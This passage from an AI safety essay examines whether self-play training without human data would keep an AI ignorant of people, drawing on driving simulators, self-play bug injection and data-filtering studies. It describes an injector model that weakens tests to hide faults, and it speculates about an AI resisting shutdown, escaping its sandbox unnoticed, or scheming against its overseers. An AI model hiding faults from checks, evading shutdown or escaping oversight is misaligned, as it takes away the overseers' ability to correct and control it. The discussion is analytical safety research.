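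Earlier projects tried similar penalties. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) reports much more human-like driving with little or no loss in performance, though Cornelisse and colleagues note that its agents practised in only 200 scenes. *SPACeR* (2025) describes self-play guided by a large model of human traffic trained on all 500,000 of Waymo's training scenes, whereas the new result is that 200 recordings can be enough.

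### From threading gaps to waiting

The agent trained without demonstrations drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps in traffic, averaging 3.8 seconds per trip. The agent trained with them averaged 6.4 seconds because it kept a greater distance from the car ahead, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions.

The reward explains some of the hurry. Training discounts a reward by 1% for every step of delay, so arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68 points and arriving after 64 steps is worth 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53. Suppose a crash loses 1 point and forfeits the reward for arriving, and waiting is safe. Rushing then gives a higher expected reward as long as the chance of a crash is below (0.68 − 0.53)/(0.68 + 1) ≈ 9%. Few human drivers would take that risk to save less than three seconds.

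The demonstrations affected the agent's pace more than its route. Without them, the agent was on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind where the human driver had been, and 2.4 metres to the side. Thirty minutes of data reduced these distances to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. At-fault crashes also became less severe. The share in which the car's speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

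### Recorded people cannot react

Real drivers usually brake when a car forces its way into a gap, but the recorded drivers in the test carry on. The test may therefore exaggerate how dangerous the agent trained without demonstrations would be among real people.

Cornelisse and colleagues also ran a test with traffic that reacts. They chose the 200 scenes in which the Waymo car's path crossed other paths most often, and ran each scene with recorded traffic and again with cars that simply stay in their lane and adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead. The table gives at-fault collision rates, with margins of error of 0.3 to 0.5 points.

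| Human demonstrations | Recorded traffic | Rule-following traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Human data helped less, and less consistently, when the other cars could react. These agents had practised in 50,000 different scenes. Among agents that had practised in 10,000, the one with 30 minutes of demonstrations did slightly worse in rule-following traffic than the one with none (3.5% against 3.2%). Rule-following cars only roughly approximate human drivers, so neither test establishes how the agents would do on a real road.

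The study also measures how well an agent fits in with other drivers, and nobody in it is trying to win. When two cars reach a narrow gap together, the one that refuses to wait gets through first, provided the other driver gives way. If getting through first counts as winning, the agent trained without human data might outplay people more often than the spiced one, but the recordings cannot show whether it does.

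### Human data in the starting positions

The agent trained without demonstrations still used some human data. In every practice scene, the cars, cyclists and pedestrians started where Waymo had recorded real ones, and each one's destination was where the real one had ended up. The researchers also used human driving to set limits on how far a car could move or turn in one step.

An agent can learn a good deal about people from this information, which Cornelisse and colleagues call scenario metadata. If a car's destination is further along the lane it starts in, the agent can infer which way traffic flows, but not how patiently the human driver got there. This may be why the agent trained without demonstrations differed from people more in pace than in route.

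The amount of scenario data mattered more than the demonstrations. In the 200 difficult scenes with recorded traffic, an agent that had practised in only ten scenes, without demonstrations, caused collisions 46.2% of the time. Practising in 50,000 scenes reduced this to 4.9%, and adding 30 minutes of demonstrations reduced it to 2.6%. Some of the first reduction came from seeing more kinds of road, which does not require human data. But 50,000 scenes of nine seconds amount to 125 hours of recorded traffic, so "thirty minutes of human data" covers only the driving that the agent learned to imitate.

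### GIGAFLOW and its nine reward terms

GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple, avoids this problem. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train an agent on altered versions of eight artificial maps, with up to 150 road users given random starting points and destinations. The agent drove 1.6 billion kilometres, about 9,500 years of driving, and used no recorded traffic.

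The human contribution came through the reward, as it did for OpenAI Five. It had nine terms:

- rewards for reaching destinations, for keeping to the lane and its direction, and for moving forward
- penalties for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and taking time

The weights of most terms varied randomly from driver to driver, so some drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few drove against traffic. Up to 5% of the drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked without warning. Because an agent could not see other drivers' settings, it had to cope with all these styles, much as the Fictitious Co-Play agent did with many cooks.

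Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one agent on three sets of driving tests without further training. The score on each runs up to 100.

| Test | Previous best | GIGAFLOW agent |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three groups of routes | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | 94.3 | 99.2 |

The nuPlan and Waymax tests use maps and traffic recorded on real roads. In Waymax, the agent had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of them. The other cars followed versions of the same simple rule that Cornelisse and colleagues used, so these were not tests with people either, although the researchers describe them as tests among human drivers.

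In a separate simulation, the agent averaged 17.5 years and more than 3 million kilometres of driving between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police. The comparison favours the agent because every other vehicle was driven by a copy of it with its settings adjusted for safety. Separately trained DORA agents also played well among their own copies.

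The agent picked up some human habits. On a Waymo measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best system that had learned from human data. These differences are larger than they look, because vehicles that never move score 0.50 and real recordings score only 0.72.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two similar agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia, for 57 and 630 simulated years. These agents scored between 17 and 30 on the three groups of CARLA routes, while GIGAFLOW's agent had scored between 92 and 99. Differences in the reward and the amount of practice may explain some of the gap, but the Tartu agents' networks were also about a tenth of the size and had never seen CARLA's maps.

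Some of the failures do seem to come from the reward. It penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the car's own lane. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the agent drove around the line through the oncoming lane. The reward also had no penalty for ignoring stop signs, because most stop-sign lines in Tartu only require drivers to give way. The agents learned to give way but not to stop. In 62% of 117 stop-sign violations, the agent had no other vehicle to give way to.

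A person learns from watching others that nobody drives around a red light this way. Without human data, the designers have to foresee the trick and forbid it. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes agents that drive from camera images and never learned from human trajectories. Its researchers still expect the most capable real-world systems to combine self-play with human data.

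### How strict an exclusion would have to be

The agent trained without human demonstrations drove less like a person than the agent trained with 30 minutes of them, although both had the same reward, scenes and amount of practice. But it completed as many clean trips, so it was not a weaker driver. It mostly lacked knowledge of how people prefer to share the road.

The other reading is that even a little human data can undo the effect of excluding it. The 200 recordings are 0.04% of Waymo's training set, yet they changed the agent's behaviour. If so little data can make a system more human-like, a developer who wants to keep human habits out would have to filter the training data almost perfectly. Cornelisse and colleagues compare their result to data poisoning, in which a tiny amount of harmful data damages a model.

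The comparison has a weakness as an argument about accidental leaks, because the researchers used the recordings deliberately. They built a model of human driving from them and penalised the agent for departing from it throughout 20 billion steps. Two hundred recordings mixed into a huge collection of other data would not have the same influence unless something in the training gave them similar weight.

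The amount of human data needed also depends on what the agent has to learn. Two hundred recordings contain about 18,000 moves, which is plenty to show that drivers usually wait their turn. In Hanabi, 1,858 human games were too few for the same general method to do well with unfamiliar partners, because the game has many more conventions. Learning to deceive or persuade people might take much more data, or much less for a system that already understands language. The driving experiments don't show which, because the agents never had to deceive or persuade anyone.

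## From games to a domain-restricted AI

The self-taught agents that beat people in Go, poker and Generals.io all practised in simulators. Premise 2 of the argument from games is that a domain-restricted AI could gain strategic skill in the same way, and premise 3 is that this skill would carry over to real conflicts with people. Both premises depend on what a simulator can contain.

### What self-play needs from a simulator

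AlphaGo Zero could play millions of practice games in a few days because a computer can apply the rules of Go exactly and with very little computation. The rules determine which moves are legal, what position follows each move and who has won, so what the program learns about these in practice also holds in a game against a person.

A contest over public opinion has no such rules. To teach an AI by self-play how to defeat a proposed law, developers would need a simulator that produced the reactions of voters, journalists and officials. If they based these reactions on records of real people, they would bring human data back into training. If they guessed, the AI would learn to win over invented people. Either way, the simulator would contain a model of people, and an AI that practised against it long enough would learn to predict that model.

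Errors in such a simulator would also add up. If it predicts each reaction correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting a chain of 20 reactions right. An AI that practises for millions of rounds will tend to find plans that succeed only because of the simulator's mistakes.

Mathematics and some of physics look more like Go. In his conversation with Shah, Garrabrant suggested that an AI could practise on problems that a computer could solve in principle by trying every possibility, then use that skill to do science. He said he did not know how to get from there to something like reliable brain scanning. Shah agreed that AI can do some scientific work without learning from people, citing AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. But he would bet against training a system this way to reason well about science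 in general. It would need something like evolution to discover how to reason, and he thinks learning this from people is much easier.

AlphaFold also shows a gap in premise 2. A protein does not respond to AlphaFold's predictions, so predicting its shape gives no practice against an opponent. A domain-restricted AI would gain strategic skill through self-play only if its field involved opponents or its developers supplied them.

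### Self-play with software bugs

Software is one technical field where developers can easily create opponents. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one language model in two roles. As the injector, it explores a real software project, breaks something and weakens the project's automatic tests so that they miss the fault. As the solver, it must repair the damage, guided only by the tests that the injector removed or weakened.

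The injector's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r = 1 − 1.8s, if s is between 0 and 1

The injector's reward is −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always fixes or never fixes. The reward is 0.82 for a bug that the solver fixes 10% of the time and 0.1 for one that it fixes half the time, so the injector does best with bugs that are hard but not impossible to fix.

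This comes close to what premise 2 describes. A system that works only on software practises hiding faults from a check, and Wei and colleagues warn that someone could misuse the ability to create bugs and weaken tests. But the check is a set of automatic tests, and there is little sign that the injector learned to outwit the solver, since a version whose reward ignored the solver's results did almost as well.

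The method still uses human data. The model was CWM-sft, a language model for code with 32 billion parameters, and such models learn from text and code that people wrote. The practice projects were also real, and the best version of the injector used the record of programmers' past changes. Wei and colleagues left out only the human-written bug reports and the tests and commands that usually come with them. The model improved by 10.4 points on one standard test of software repair and 7.8 on another, more than a version trained with the omitted material.

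Wei and colleagues doubt that a system could get far with less outside data. Some earlier projects claim to use almost none, but they too start from a language model. Wei and colleagues think such training cannot add knowledge beyond what the model already contains and the rules of its practice environment. They compare it to a person who can learn only by running Python programs, and who could master the language but never learn what real software projects contain. If they are right, a system trained only on exact rules would learn little about people, but also little about practical engineering.

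### Learning from experience

David Silver, one of AlphaGo Zero's creators, is more optimistic. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that new agents will reach superhuman ability by learning "predominantly from experience", which leaves room for some human data. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, these agents would use internal simulations to predict the consequences of their actions and keep adapting to their surroundings for months or years.

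Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. It was registered in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, and its stated goal is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) reported in April that it had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, without an established product. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it hired six researchers and executives as "cofounders" (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously,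 but not that it works outside games.

Success would not achieve the exclusion that the safety proposals want. An agent that learns for years by acting in the real world will meet people and learn how they behave, the same way it learns everything else. Even if its training included no human examples, it would end up with a model of human behavior.

### Which conflicts resemble Go

Premise 3 is more plausible for some conflicts than for others. The table compares several conflicts by what a simulator would need to contain for an AI to practise them.

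| Contest | What a simulator must contain |
|---|---|
| Go | The rules |
| Finding a flaw in a security program | A copy of the program |
| Building a better drone than a rival | Physics, and the designs the rival might try |
| Avoiding shutdown for a month | The computer system, and how its operators would respond |
| Winning support for a policy | Voters, officials and the press |

Security flaws are the strongest case for premise 3. A copy of a program behaves exactly as the original does, so an AI could practise breaking into the copy without any information about the people who wrote the program. If it broke out of its sandbox quickly and unnoticed, its overseers would have no chance to respond. A large enough lead in weapons, energy or manufacturing might also make the other side's habits almost irrelevant, as they are to a Go program.

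An AI might not need to know that its opponents are human to outplay them. After the conversation between Garrabrant and Shah, someone in the audience suggested that a system with a general theory of agents could attack whoever was running its sandbox. Garrabrant said that reasoning about agents in general worried him, though less than reasoning about people. He was unsure whether a system could do anything very powerful without reasoning about agents.

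Unlike a person losing to a Go program, who cannot change the rules or get outside help, people in a real conflict with an AI can cut its power, refuse to build what it designs, pass laws and recruit allies. A simulator that left out these responses would not prepare the AI for such a conflict.

An AI would also have to turn technology into influence over people. Another member of the audience argued that whoever invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have gained a great strategic advantage. Shah thought this would be hard for anyone who was not already a major power, and a third person could not see how to take over the world with such weapons, even if massive destruction were acceptable. Threats work only if others believe them, and lasting control needs people who will cooperate. This kind of contest is more like Diplomacy, where DORA did no better than an average player, than like Go.

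Premise 3 is therefore most convincing for short conflicts that a technical advantage can settle before people react. It is much weaker when the AI needs people's help or has to deal with their reactions over time.

### Whether the ignorance would last

An AI trained without human examples could still learn about people, because engineering data contains many clues about them. The size of a keypad indicates the size of a finger, and a rule that locks an account after several wrong passwords suggests that people forget. A software project's history records which mistakes programmers make and how long they take to notice them.

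A commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* took this point further, arguing that almost every practical way of describing the world reflects human concerns, with quantum field theory perhaps the only exception. Another commenter replied that the aim is to avoid particular dangers, such as manipulation, and not to make an AI independent of everything human. The reply is reasonable, since knowing the size of a finger doesn't help anyone deceive people. But the account rule and the project history are closer to knowledge that would help, because they concern the errors people make.

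Language models can also learn from traces of a subject in their training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that researchers could get some basic French out of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, although it was trained on English documents with only occasional French phrases.

An AI would learn more while in use, from its operators' instructions and corrections and from anyone it competed with. Such learning can be fast: the Overcooked agent that trained with varied artificial partners adapted to strangers within a one-minute round.

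A more capable system might also look for the information itself. Shah argued that a scientific AI with goals of its own could seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world and the people in it. It might then learn about people quickly and turn against them. He therefore considered the approach less risky than human oversight for a system somewhat smarter than people, but much more frightening for one far smarter. Garrabrant did not want to rely on it forever either. He wanted to use it to postpone the harder problem until people had better tools for it.

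### Filtering a subject out of a language model

No one has run an experiment to remove knowledge of people from a capable AI. The nearest evidence comes from attempts to keep knowledge of a dangerous or specialised subject out of language models by filtering their training text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, using harmless related knowledge as a stand-in. They compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 specialist documents. Their stricter filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text.

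The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what such a model knows, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not harm the models' general knowledge.

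The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on the specialist documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is still not much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting good training text, since the documents and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

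Supplying the information in the prompt was far easier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of the forbidden subject, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

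Rathi and Radford filtered more precisely, deleting individual words and phrases instead of whole documents to remove medical knowledge while trying to keep the rest of biology. They trained models of several sizes, up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. It scored close to chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams and lost only a little of its general biology knowledge. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing.

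This model was also harder to retrain. Recovering the missing ability took 13 times as much medical text as it did for a model that had learned medicine and then had that knowledge suppressed by a leading method. But even a small increase in the filter's error rate made filtering much less effective. Rathi and Radford also warn that larger models might learn a subject from a few examples the filter misses, or from material they find with a search tool.

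Models trained on data with medical text filtered out learned very little medicine, but their internal states still distinguished medical words from other words almost as well as an unfiltered model's did, and the gap shrank as the models grew. A model trained without human data might similarly detect that part of the world was missing from its training, and if it could investigate, that information would show it where to look.

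### Why people are harder to filter out than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text. It seems to work less well for general tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it.

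Much of what goes into an AI's model of people is spread across many kinds of text. A filter could remove psychology papers and advertising manuals, but novels, news reports, emails and history books also show that people resent insults and trust friends. Removing all of that would leave something like the purely scientific training data that Hubinger proposed for STEM AI. An attacker trying to restore the missing knowledge would also no longer face the main obstacle, getting the data, because text about how people behave is plentiful and free.

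A narrower filter might be more practical. Rathi and Radford suggest removing text about how researchers test and monitor AI, including descriptions of traps that tempt a model to misbehave. This could make it harder for a model to scheme against its developers, though Rathi and Radford have not tested the idea. A model trained this way would understand people in general but know less about its overseers' particular methods.

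### The cost in human oversight

Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed since the 2019 post, and he now stressed how easily people can check what an AI is doing. If an AI is supposed to think only about physics, an inspector has to notice whether it is thinking about people at all. If it may think about people, the inspector has to tell honest reasoning about them from manipulative reasoning. Garrabrant thought twenty years of work might make the first task possible, but he saw no hope for the second.

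Shah was more optimistic about oversight, and his preferred methods require the AI to learn about its overseers. In iterated amplification, people break a hard problem into smaller steps and the AI learns from how they do it. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Both methods give feedback on the reasoning as well as the result. A judgement about whether each step of the reasoning was sensible contains a lot of information about the person judging, while a test of whether a bridge design holds a given weight contains little about people.

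Shah guessed that such feedback might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold, but would add only about 1% in a sales system, which has to model people anyway. He made up the tenfold figure to illustrate the point. Before the conversation, he had not appreciated how much human information this feedback would add.

Excluding human models therefore rules out this kind of training, but people could still judge the system's results and inspect its internal workings for forbidden subjects. However, its way of reasoning would have developed without human guidance, and Garrabrant accepted that it might be alien and hard to understand. Developers would have to choose between a system with unfamiliar reasoning and one that has learned how its judges think.

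Neither man expected exclusion to succeed. Garrabrant still wanted more research on it because few people were doing any and he was not satisfied with the alternatives. Shah thought a plan based on iterated amplification was more than a hundred times as likely to work, but he supported steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

### Plans that depend on how people respond

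Kumar and Garrabrant hope that an AI without human models could help to secure a better future. Another commenter on *Thoughts on Human Models* objected that a plan to change the world has to anticipate how society will respond to each step, which such an AI could not do. In the commenter's view, people would have to come up with the plans themselves, and the AI would contribute some narrow ability, such as a powerful new technology.

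The commenter also argued that each bit of information about what people want halves the number of possible behaviours an AI must choose between, so ten bits leave one in 1,024 and twenty leave about one in a million. The most useful AI would be the one that had gathered the most bits and interpreted them correctly, so it would understand people very well. Developers could accept a less useful system, but the commenter thought this would require either strong global coordination or a single developer with a large lead.

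This objection to the proposals also applies to premise 3. An AI that cannot predict how society will respond is poorly equipped to carry out a long plan against it. The same ignorance limits both its usefulness to its developers and its ability to harm them.

The limit would be hard to maintain while people used the system. Suppose engineers ask it to design a power grid, and it proposes one that the public would reject. They could revise the plan themselves or explain to the AI why people would object. Explaining is quicker, and the filtering experiments suggest that it would work, since models that had never learned a subject used it well once the relevant text was in the prompt. Each explanation would make the AI more useful but also give it a little more of the knowledge that its developers had tried to keep out.
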